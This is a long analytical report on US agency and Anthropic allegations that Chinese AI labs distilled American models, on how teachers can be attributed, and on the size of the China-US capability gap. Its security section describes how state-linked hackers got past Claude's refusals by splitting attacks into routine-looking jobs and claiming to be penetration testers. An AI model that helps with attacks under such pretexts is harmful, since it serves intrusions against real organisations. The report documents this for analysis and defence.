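| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex and 5.2 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic's two reports support much of this, including the claim that Z.AI used Opus 4.8, though neither names StepFun. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may be repeating its evidence rather than confirming it.

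The phrase "billions of tokens" is too vague to show the scale of the activity. Anthropic's two reports attribute a total of about 206 million exchanges to five of the six companies. If each exchange averaged 3,000 tokens, that would be more than 600 billion tokens from Claude alone. The agencies may have counted only the activity they could confirm, or they may have chosen a phrase they could be sure was true.

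The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, "not a supplement" to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they don't compare the campaigns with the companies' own research, which could be even larger. They also describe much of the activity in modest terms. For example, they say Alibaba distilled American models to improve skills such as customer-service dialogue.

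The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. On the scale American intelligence agencies normally use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, though the advisory doesn't specify whether it follows that scale. Awareness alone would show little, since Chinese officials have known about the allegations at least since January 2025, when a White House adviser accused DeepSeek on television. The advisory's attribution section contains no evidence that they ordered or paid for the campaigns.

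The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training-cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had disclosed that the figure covered only the official training run. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February would have added less than $60,000 at list prices.

### Dates that don't fit

The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled the listed models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those American models existed, but it later updated both under similar names. For each American model, the table shows the first DeepSeek release that came at least four weeks later. Four weeks is a rough minimum for collecting answers, training on them and testing the result.

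| American model | Released | First DeepSeek release at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 |
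| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

DeepSeek could have used every model on the list to train later versions of V3 or R1, but not by mid-2025, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that. The agencies probably gave the wrong end date or merged lists from different periods. The error matters most for the original R1, which alarmed investors. DeepSeek can't have trained it on any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models listed, which leaves only OpenAI's older ones.

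The other entries have similar faults. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only an update such as M2.1 could have been trained on its outputs. The agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its API in January 2024, though they may have meant GPT-3.5. The list of models Moonshot allegedly distilled includes both Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are the same model. OpenAI never sold a "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", although it did sell GPT-4.1 mini and nano.

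Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and build on the model, and doesn't forbid training a competitor on the model's outputs. Moonshot could have run gpt-oss-20b on its own computers without faking an account or evading a regional block. On the published facts, this entry describes lawful use of a free product, although it appears in a list of "malicious" activity.

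These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against public records, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. Readers have little evidence besides the lists, because the agencies publish no account data or per-company request counts.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most disputed charge concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Seven weeks later, the agencies wrote in the advisory that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

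A high score can't show where a model's skills came from, though K3's performance made the charge tempting. The model had appeared only a week before Kratsios's post, and a Fortune headline, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), put it level with Anthropic's best public model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, further from Fable 5's 60 than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59. It also describes a change to K3's internal connections that saved 20 percent of the training computation in Moonshot's published experiments.

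Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and complained that officials had offered no justification. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, questioned the timeline. He wrote that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

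Xian's argument rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's answers, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot added such answers at the end. Developers use a teacher model's answers mostly in the late stages of training, and the last of these stages took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3. At the average rate Anthropic reported, Moonshot could have collected 3.75 million exchanges in 15 days, more than in its entire campaign before February. The window may also have been longer, because some users already had Fable 5 in the first half of June. Still, Moonshot would have had to collect the data, train on it, test the model and prepare the launch in a few weeks at most.

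Anthropic's own September report is a bigger problem for the charge, because it came out two days after the advisory and doesn't repeat the central claim that Moonshot copied Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable in the case of Z.AI, which tried to copy the model's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. In the Moonshot case, Anthropic says that the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus, and it doesn't mention Fable.

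The agencies may have had other sources, such as a reseller's records or information from a cloud company. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may also have been confused. Opus answered the requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, so Moonshot may have asked for Fable and received Opus. The public evidence fairly strongly supports the claim that Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning in the months around K3's launch, but only weakly supports the claim that it trained K3 on Fable 5.

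### Looking for a teacher in the student's style

Outsiders can also study the Chinese models' writing. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, then asked frontier models to identify each text's developer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, they were right at most 35 percent of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

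Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Another is that the judges had read far less text from Chinese models and fell back on a familiar name. That would explain the errors in general, but not why K3 reminds them of Claude and Qwen of GPT. K3 does seem to have picked up something of Claude's manner. It could have done so from the exchanges Anthropic describes, from transcripts bought from a reseller or from the large amount of Claude's writing now on the web. The result for Qwen is a warning against reading too much into style, since Anthropic blames Alibaba for by far the largest campaign against Claude. (Anthropic's claim covers Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, and Alibaba may have changed teachers for 3.8.)

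A more systematic method ignores vocabulary and looks at grammar. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, give the suspected student and several possible teachers the same questions. They replace each word with its part of speech, count the sequences of three to five such labels, and discard the sequences that all the candidates use at similar rates. Then they measure how far the student's pattern lies from each candidate's. Because some models write in a way that resembles everyone else, they correct the distance:

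score = average of (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) ÷ spread of the other candidates' distances

The model with the lowest score is the most likely teacher. Suppose a student's distance is 0.28 from GPT and 0.30 from Claude. If the other models average 0.30 from GPT, with a spread of 0.04, GPT's score is −0.5. If they average 0.42 from Claude, with a spread of 0.06, Claude's score is −2.0. Claude is then the more likely teacher even though the student is slightly closer to GPT, because nearly all the other models are also close to GPT, while the student is unusually close to Claude. When the two lowest scores are nearly equal, the result is inconclusive.

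Jang and colleagues tested this method on 12 public models that others had developed from two small students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without any more of R1's answers. The method picked R1 for all 12, with both mathematical and conversational questions, and correctly did not pick R1 for the two models from which DeepSeek had made the students. An earlier grammar-based method picked R1 for nine of the 12 with mathematical questions and for only one with conversational questions.

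So a teacher's habits can survive later training, which makes the approach promising for cases like K3. But the models tested were small and had learned from one known teacher, while a frontier developer may mix answers from many. The method also requires the true teacher to be among the candidates. Jang and colleagues warn that successive releases from one company may produce text too similar to tell apart, so the method might link K3 to Claude without showing whether the teacher was Fable 5 or Opus. Failure to identify a teacher wouldn't clear a company either.

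### Models that call themselves Claude

Users sometimes post exchanges in which a Chinese model says it is Claude or ChatGPT as proof of distillation. A model trained on many of Claude's answers might well repeat Claude's name, but the name, like the ChatGPT answers in DeepSeek's training data, can also come from ordinary web pages.

Users have also reported the reverse, with Claude Opus 4.8 calling itself Qwen when asked in Chinese what model it was, even through Anthropic's official API. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* attributes this to a mix of stray training data, sensitivity to the wording of the question and possibly rerouted requests, and notes that one user got the correct answer by asking in English. Few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had distilled Qwen, and the same caution should apply to Kimi.

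Anthropic's September report raises another possible explanation for a "Kimi" that called itself Claude. If Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding customers' requests to Claude, the response may have come from Claude itself. Testing a downloaded copy of the model rules this out.

A distilled model may also show no sign of its origin, because developers can delete the teacher model's name from the training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Training on the resulting transcripts would teach a student model to call itself MiniMax. Self-identification is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence than the logs or a controlled comparison of style.

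### The companies' replies

The accused companies have said very little in 2026. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's February memo. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's charges when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Xian's post in July is the most specific answer from anyone at Moonshot, but it was one employee's remark about Fable 5 and did not address the millions of exchanges with other Claude models. Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI do not appear to have publicly answered the September accusations. Beijing has replied in general terms.

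A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt, because one facing possible sanctions or lawsuits has good reason to say nothing even if it is innocent. It could, however, release material for outsiders to test. DistillDetect, an existing method, compares a finished model with a copy saved before the suspected distillation. In trials by Jang and colleagues using mathematical questions, it identified the teacher of all 12 models when it had such a copy, but of only three when the copy had already been distilled. With conversational questions, it identified the teacher of at most four in either case. Moonshot could publish a copy of K3 from before its final tuning, although finding no sign of distillation in mathematics would not rule out that K3 learned to write or code from Claude.

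## How much of China's progress distillation explains

Chinese AI companies have much less computing power than their American rivals, yet in mid-2026 their best models were probably only four to eight months behind. The NSA, CISA and FBI treat distillation as the main reason, calling it the "critical core" of six companies' development. Researchers who have studied or visited the Chinese laboratories give more credit to engineering, talent and data. No outsider has measured how much distillation contributed, but the way the gap has changed over time makes the strongest claims about its role hard to defend.

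### The size of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government on its own set of benchmarks, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rated GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

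A week later Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated two very different lags for K3, one from the Artificial Analysis index and one from a preliminary ECI score.

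Two estimates of the lag cover Chinese models in general. In Shao's interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, put it at six to nine months on benchmarks. He added that he had always found closed models better in general use, in ways that are hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts the lag at three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents in Chinese.

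| Source | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Stanford and Bloomberg evidently used different measures, since the American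 lead is unlikely to have tripled between March and May.

A percentage also depends heavily on how hard the test is. The ECI deals with this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. An October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives Fable 5 an ECI of 163 and K3 an ECI of 158 (SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*). If s is 0.2, Fable 5 would score 65 percent and K3 40 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, they would score 99 and 97 percent. The same difference in capability therefore produces a much larger difference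 in scores on the harder benchmark.

The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points correspond to roughly four months. This conversion is approximate. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by eight points since January, which is about seven months at that rate, but the lag was only four months when it measured the time directly. The two measures can differ because a big new American release immediately widens the gap in points, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

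### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking or very long inputs. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

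CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice matters. The last column below compares the two models' odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) to reduce the distortion when both scores are close to 100 percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5% | 79.0% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
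| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |

GLM-5.2 did well on one software test, SWE-bench Verified, but was far behind on the other, PortBench. SWE-bench Verified is public, so a developer can practise on similar problems or even train on the answers by accident, whereas PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. The difference in results is what one would expect if Z.AI had tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

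Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the two hacking tests are public and also show wide gaps. But Z.AI published no hacking scores, so it had less reason to prepare for those tests. Distillation may add to the problem, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. If so, some of the apparent narrowing that came from distillation did not reflect a general gain in ability.

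Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because it leaves out the time an American model spends in the laboratory before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as Fable 5, from 24 February 2026. Selected outsiders received it on 7 April, and Fable 5 followed in June. Chinese developers used to publish a model within about a week of finishing its training, Lambert says in a podcast (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*). scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add a month to the real gap, and believed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The companies have since released both models.

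Each figure in months is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Newer American models don't change that figure for K3, but they do change how long a Chinese company will need to match the current best. Based on past trends, the same analyst projected that Moonshot and Z.AI would each reach Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its release, compared with K3's lag of only about five months.

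### Why distillation could explain much of it

American officials don't claim that China has caught up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" in a clip played on a Brookings podcast in June 2026. The question is how Chinese companies stay so close with so few chips. More computing generally produces better models, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

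A company in MiniMax's position can invent better methods, copy other companies' methods or train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI argues that the first two do little to offset a tenfold disadvantage. American laboratories have more chips for experiments and pay researchers more, and they can copy whatever Chinese companies publish. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the company that is behind.

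Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computing a laboratory needs several times over, though not tenfold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of the method, so sixfold is an upper limit. The following formula turns such a saving into a share of the disadvantage:

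share made up = log(saving) ÷ log(disadvantage)

With a tenfold disadvantage in computing, a threefold saving closes 48 percent of the gap and a fivefold saving 70 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale because savings in computing multiply. This is the best quantitative support for the officials' view. But Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and some of it measures savings in text or model size, which may not translate directly into computing. The calculation also uses what distillation could save in principle, and a Chinese company may save much less when a model's reasoning is hidden and its accounts are banned.

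SCSP's report, written from a national security perspective, collects disclosures from February and June 2026 in which Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to four Chinese companies. The report also charts the ECI gap over time and notes that "convergence does not establish causation".

| Date | Approximate gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
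| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| July 2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

By far the largest fall in the gap came before February 2025, although the agencies' joint advisory dates the campaigns back only to "at least late 2024". During 2025, when the agencies say several companies were distilling American models, the gap roughly tripled. This timing fits poorly with the idea that large-scale distillation drove the convergence. The officials could reasonably reply that Chinese developers had collected ChatGPT's answers earlier without anyone counting, or that the gap would have grown even more in 2025 without distillation, but the chart doesn't support either claim.

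scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally and found that, on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation would be one explanation. Following a path that someone else has already found is also easier, and the index uses visible tests that any company can train for. The analyst had also picked the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, which makes an unusual acceleration more likely to appear.

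### Engineering, talent and data

At an April hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Kyle Chan testified that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress (Chan). He pointed to published innovations such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs. Z.AI, one of several companies that adopted the technique, didn't need an American model to learn it because DeepSeek had described it in a paper. Chan also listed smuggled chips and overseas computing among the likely causes of China's progress.

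Lambert accepts that distillation can be very useful when a model moves into a new field. His example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A Chinese team could gather physics problems and a frontier model's answers, then use these for a first round of fine-tuning. But overall, he thinks distillation matters less than it did, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

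On the podcast, Lambert and Brand suggest several other causes. They believe Chinese laboratories had much more computing power for their 2026 models than for the previous generation, through smuggling, data centres in Malaysia and new Chinese chips. The laboratories also have fewer customers, which leaves more chips for research. Brand, who visited the laboratories with Lambert in the spring, describes teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model very good.

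Beren Millidge and Kevin Xu see distillation mainly as a cheap source of data. American laboratories pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that Chinese companies get similar material from American models because it costs much less, and that China has plenty of experts who could write it instead. On this view, a company that lost access to Claude would pay more for its data and carry on. Millidge's employer distils other companies' models, so he has some interest in playing down the practice.

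Xu, in his blog Interconnected, adds that China has almost no industry that supplies such data. He therefore expected independent start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to be the most tempted to distil. He thought Alibaba and Xiaomi needed it less because they could use data from their other businesses, and he noted that Anthropic had not accused them. Anthropic has since accused both, and attributed by far the largest campaign to Alibaba. Data shortages may still explain why companies distil, but having a rich parent company evidently doesn't remove the incentive.

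Chinese laboratories can also buy the same data as American ones, but later. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American laboratories pay tens of millions of dollars or more for exclusive access to specialised data sets, and that Chinese laboratories wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. If this is common, it would help a Chinese company stay only a few months behind without any distillation. But this is one person's account, and Lambert heard from other laboratories that they used little outside data. By July he was hearing of new Chinese data companies.

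The sceptics make a good case that several causes were at work, but they haven't measured those causes any better than the officials have measured distillation. The causes also depend on each other. Claude's answers are useless to a company with no chips to train on, and they help most when a company has some chips but not enough. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They think the answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. They single out distillation among the American sources because they consider its influence "plausibly significant" and the problem fixable.

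### Evidence that would separate the two views

Outsiders can't retrain a Chinese model without the outputs it learned from American models, so they have to look for indirect evidence of how much distillation matters. If it explains most of China's progress, Chinese models should be strongest in skills that American models readily demonstrate and weakest in skills that American models refuse to demonstrate. They should also fall behind when American companies keep a model private or block extraction. If sceptics are right that distillation matters less, Chinese companies that stop distilling should recover once they have replaced the data, and their models should sometimes acquire skills that no American model has shown.

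K3's hacking results seem at first to fit the officials' view. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a distiller would collect few good examples of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain K3's weakness.

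Measured in months, though, K3 does not look unusually weak at hacking. It scored above GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found about level with Opus 4.6 from February. That would put K3 a little over five months behind at most, about the same as its lag on the general index. American models had simply improved very quickly at hacking that spring. K3's overall hacking score is also uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

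### The delays of November 2026

The closest thing to a real test of distillation's importance came in the autumn, when American companies strengthened their safeguards against it. Two people told Reuters that GLM-5.5 had missed its November date, and one of them said the safeguards were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. This is the first report that a lack of answers from American models delayed a particular Chinese model, but it is weak evidence.

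The explanation comes from one unnamed person. Readers can't tell whether that person worked on the model or had a reason to blame American restrictions instead of Z.AI's own engineering. "Partly" could also mean a small or large share of the delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.AI built its latest release, and that increase could easily cause delays by itself.

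Two American restrictions also arrived close together. Anthropic began its new checks on 31 August, and the US rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so it probably caused little of the original delay. But the same person expected it to push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the model arrives in March, nobody outside Z.AI will be able to tell how much each restriction delayed it.

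Z.AI also kept releasing models. It published GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said a new design let this much smaller model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a reason to wait for independent tests of that claim. If it is true, the safeguards have not stopped Z.AI's progress, though the company may have collected the data for GLM-5.4 before the safeguards improved.

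The report's other forecast is that Moonshot's six-month cycle could stretch to a year or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. This supports the view that chips matter a great deal, but has no direct bearing on distillation.

Even a delay caused entirely by the safeguards would fit both views, because Xu predicted "a temporary setback" for companies that relied on distillation. The views differ about what happens next. If distillation is the core of Z.AI's method, its models should fall further behind with each American release while the safeguards hold. If it is a shortcut, Z.AI should return to its usual lag after finding other data. A company that trains on Chinese chips would be a better test, because the safeguards would affect it but the computing rule would not. Brand mentions one candidate, the food-delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a recent LongCat model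 entirely on such chips.

### Catching up and overtaking

Distillation is much better suited to catching up than to overtaking. A company can copy a skill only after another model has it, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. In Epoch AI's example, a new training run might take three months, and the American company keeps improving in the meantime. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for scarce computing and concludes that only one, a company's own inventions, offers a chance of passing the frontier.

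Interconnected goes further and claims that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, although the people who build the student can surpass the teacher's developers. The claim about models is too strong. Interconnects describes a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling versions of Opus into Sonnet. A student that is also trained with reinforcement learning isn't limited to what its teacher could do.

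K3's win over Fable 5 in front-end coding shows that a Chinese model can take the lead in one skill, but not that it leads in general capability. In the trend lines that scaling01 fitted, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never do on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, the skills on which Moonshot concentrated.

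Lambert told Shao that Chinese laboratories excel at taking a proven idea and making it cheaper, while OpenAI has repeatedly introduced new kinds of model. Lambert expected the gap between American and Chinese models to grow because American companies could pay for larger models, but by July he thought it was shrinking. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can obtain. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

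## What access and distillation mean for security

American officials and companies warn that Chinese access to American models endangers national security in four ways. Hackers can use an American model directly. Chinese companies can publish the weights of powerful models, which nobody can then recall. A distilled model may have the original model's skills without its safeguards. China's armed forces may build their own systems from the outputs of American models. The evidence is strongest for direct misuse, then for the spread of open weights, then for lost safeguards. It is weakest for the claim that distillation has made China's military more capable.

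### Hackers with Claude accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. It concluded with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic did not accuse any Chinese AI company of taking part, and the hackers used Claude to carry out attacks rather than to collect training data.

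Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The hackers had built a program that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job could pass for routine technical work, which hid the attack's purpose from Claude. The program connected Claude to ordinary open-source security tools. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. This got around Claude's training to refuse such work until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

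Anthropic gives working times for two parts of the operation:

| Task | Claude's work | Claude's time | Operators' work | Operators' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an attack, then used it | 1–4 hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | 2–10 minutes |
| Stealing a database | Logged in with stolen passwords, copied account data, created a hidden account, sorted the results | 2–6 hours | Approved what to take | 5–20 minutes |

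Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it did not publish the calculation. In these two examples, people supplied between about 1 and 14 percent of the combined working time. Time is a poor measure of who ran the attack, however, because people built the program, chose the targets and decided when to break in and what to steal.

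Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts disagreed about how much of this was new. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* both reported doubts about the degree of automation. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would stamp out open-source models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on open models, and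 Meta had an equally obvious interest in opposing them.

A more practical objection is that Anthropic published no server addresses, malware samples or other traces that defenders could look for in their networks, so outsiders couldn't confirm the campaign or its link to the Chinese state. Anthropic did include such traces in its September 2026 report on misuse, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, though it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

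Evidence of a similar operation, independent of any AI company's private records, appeared in June 2026. Researchers at Hunt.io, a security company, found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code together with DeepSeek V4 Pro to work out how to bypass defences, rewrite attack code and create phishing pages. They took employee data from a Thai government system, breached an Afghan government complaints system and attacked companies in Taiwan. SC Media identifies the attackers only as Chinese actors, so the case doesn't confirm state sponsorship.

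Weapons researchers have also used Claude directly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarises two cases from Anthropic's September report. In one, a user posing as an American defence supplier had Claude draft the specification for an anti-torpedo system, compare it with public information about US Navy systems and prepare a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy. In the other, a defence researcher used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for attacks on air defences. At one point the software's default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries, air bases and a command bunker. Both cases concern design work, and neither shows that China's armed forces adopted the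 results.

The argument about direct misuse is weakest on how much Claude added. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, and a well-funded state service could have employed more people instead. Anthropic's best answer is that the model makes those extra people unnecessary. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. According to Anthropic, the users in the two weapons cases didn't need its strongest models.

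Distillation plays no part in this harm, so preventing it would not stop the hackers. Better checks on customers would help, but a state intelligence service can supply convincing false identities. Hackers who lose their accounts can also switch to another model, as the group that Hunt.io found was already doing.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002's activity and banned accounts as it found them. It could do this because every request to Claude passes through servers that Anthropic controls or can monitor. Once DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model's weights, the company can't ban users, watch for attacks or withdraw the model, because anyone may already have a copy.

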